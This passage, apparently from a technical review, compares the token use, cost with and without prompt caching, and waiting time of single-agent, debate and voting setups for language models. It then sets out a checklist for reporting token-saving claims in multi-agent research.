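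| Method | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, long reasoning | 40,000 | $0.36 | $0.36 | 400 seconds |
| Debate | 180,000 | $0.64 | $0.27 | 40 seconds |
| Vote over nine answers | 189,000 | $0.68 | $0.26 | 20 seconds |

The single agent with long reasoning uses the fewest tokens and costs the least without caching, followed by the debate and then the vote. Caching reverses the cost order, because the debate and the vote mostly re-read the same report at a tenth of the normal price, while the single agent writes expensive output. Waiting time follows the same reversed order. Setups matched on tokens can also differ in cost. With caching, the debate costs $0.273 and the nine-answer vote $0.258, so the vote would need ten answers to cost at least as much as the debate.

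The ranking depends on the length of the shared material and the discount for cached tokens. Providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, which was 1,024 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so caching can't help with a 200-token school problem. *Context Has a Price* (2026) reports cached prices between 2.5% and 10% of the normal input price. In its runs of coding agents, cached tokens made up 18 to 30% of the bill at the 2.5% price and would have made up 90 to 95% with no discount.

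Because any change to a prompt breaks the cache from that point on, shortening a history can even raise the bill. If c is the cached price as a share of the normal price, removing B tokens saves cB on each of the R remaining calls and costs (1−c)S once, where S is the number of tokens after the change. The removal pays for itself when

$$R\,c\,B > (1-c)\,S.$$

If cached tokens cost 10% as much as fresh ones, deleting a 2,000-token message saves the equivalent of 200 fresh tokens on each later call. But if 10,000 tokens follow the message, they must be processed again at full price, which adds a one-time cost equivalent to 9,000 fresh tokens. The deletion therefore saves money only if the agent makes more than 45 further calls, or more than 195 if cached tokens cost 2.5% as much as fresh ones. *Think or Remember* (2026) cites a study by Hoy and colleagues in which rewriting the prompt at every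 call reduced input tokens but increased the estimated cost for two models, Opus and Kimi.

An agent may also behave differently after compression. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents and found that summarising the history raised GPT-5.5's cost per task from $0.34 to $2.67, because the agent kept rechecking its earlier results. Using several agents multiplied the cost per task by between 1.7 and 4.0, depending on the group of models. Caching can change which setup is cheaper, but in this study using several agents cost more whether repeated input was charged at the full or the cached price.

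A team's waiting time should also be compared with a single agent's. Gao and colleagues define a team's parallelism gain as the total time of all its model and tool calls divided by the elapsed time. In the report example, the gain is nine for the vote, four for the debate and one for the single agent. The measure compares a team only with itself working one call at a time, so a team that does a lot of unnecessary work can have a high gain and still be slower than one agent. Running more agents at once did not guarantee a higher gain in their tests, where Kimi K2.5 kept the most helpers busy but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain.

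### What a savings claim should report

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a reporting card for comparisons between teams and single models. For a claim that pruning or compression saves tokens, the same principles call for the following:

- The results of the original team and of a single model with at least as much of a named resource, along with the way the single model used it (voting, longer reasoning or both).
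- Fresh input, cache writes, cached input, hidden reasoning and visible output as separate figures for every call, including calls to judges, routers and compressors, since a compressor can use more tokens than the agents it serves.
- The cost in money, with the date of the prices and the share of input that the calculation treats as cached.
- The time a user waits, and how many calls ran at once.
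- The tokens used for training or searching, and the number of tasks needed to recover them, which for some pruning methods is in the thousands.
- The number of test questions and the uncertainty of the difference in accuracy, so that readers can see how large a loss the test could have missed.
- Whether all agents had the same evidence, and whether the single model had the same tools and checks. In one comparison in the audit, the scores were 96.5% and 57.0%, but the two systems did not have the same tools.

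Searching for the best topology can also inflate the reported accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search among 20 topologies, none of which had any real advantage. Picking the best one without accounting for the search produced a false gain in 24.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% for a procedure that accounted for it. Researchers who test a debate can use a vote over the agents' opening answers as a baseline, which requires no further model calls because they already have those answers.
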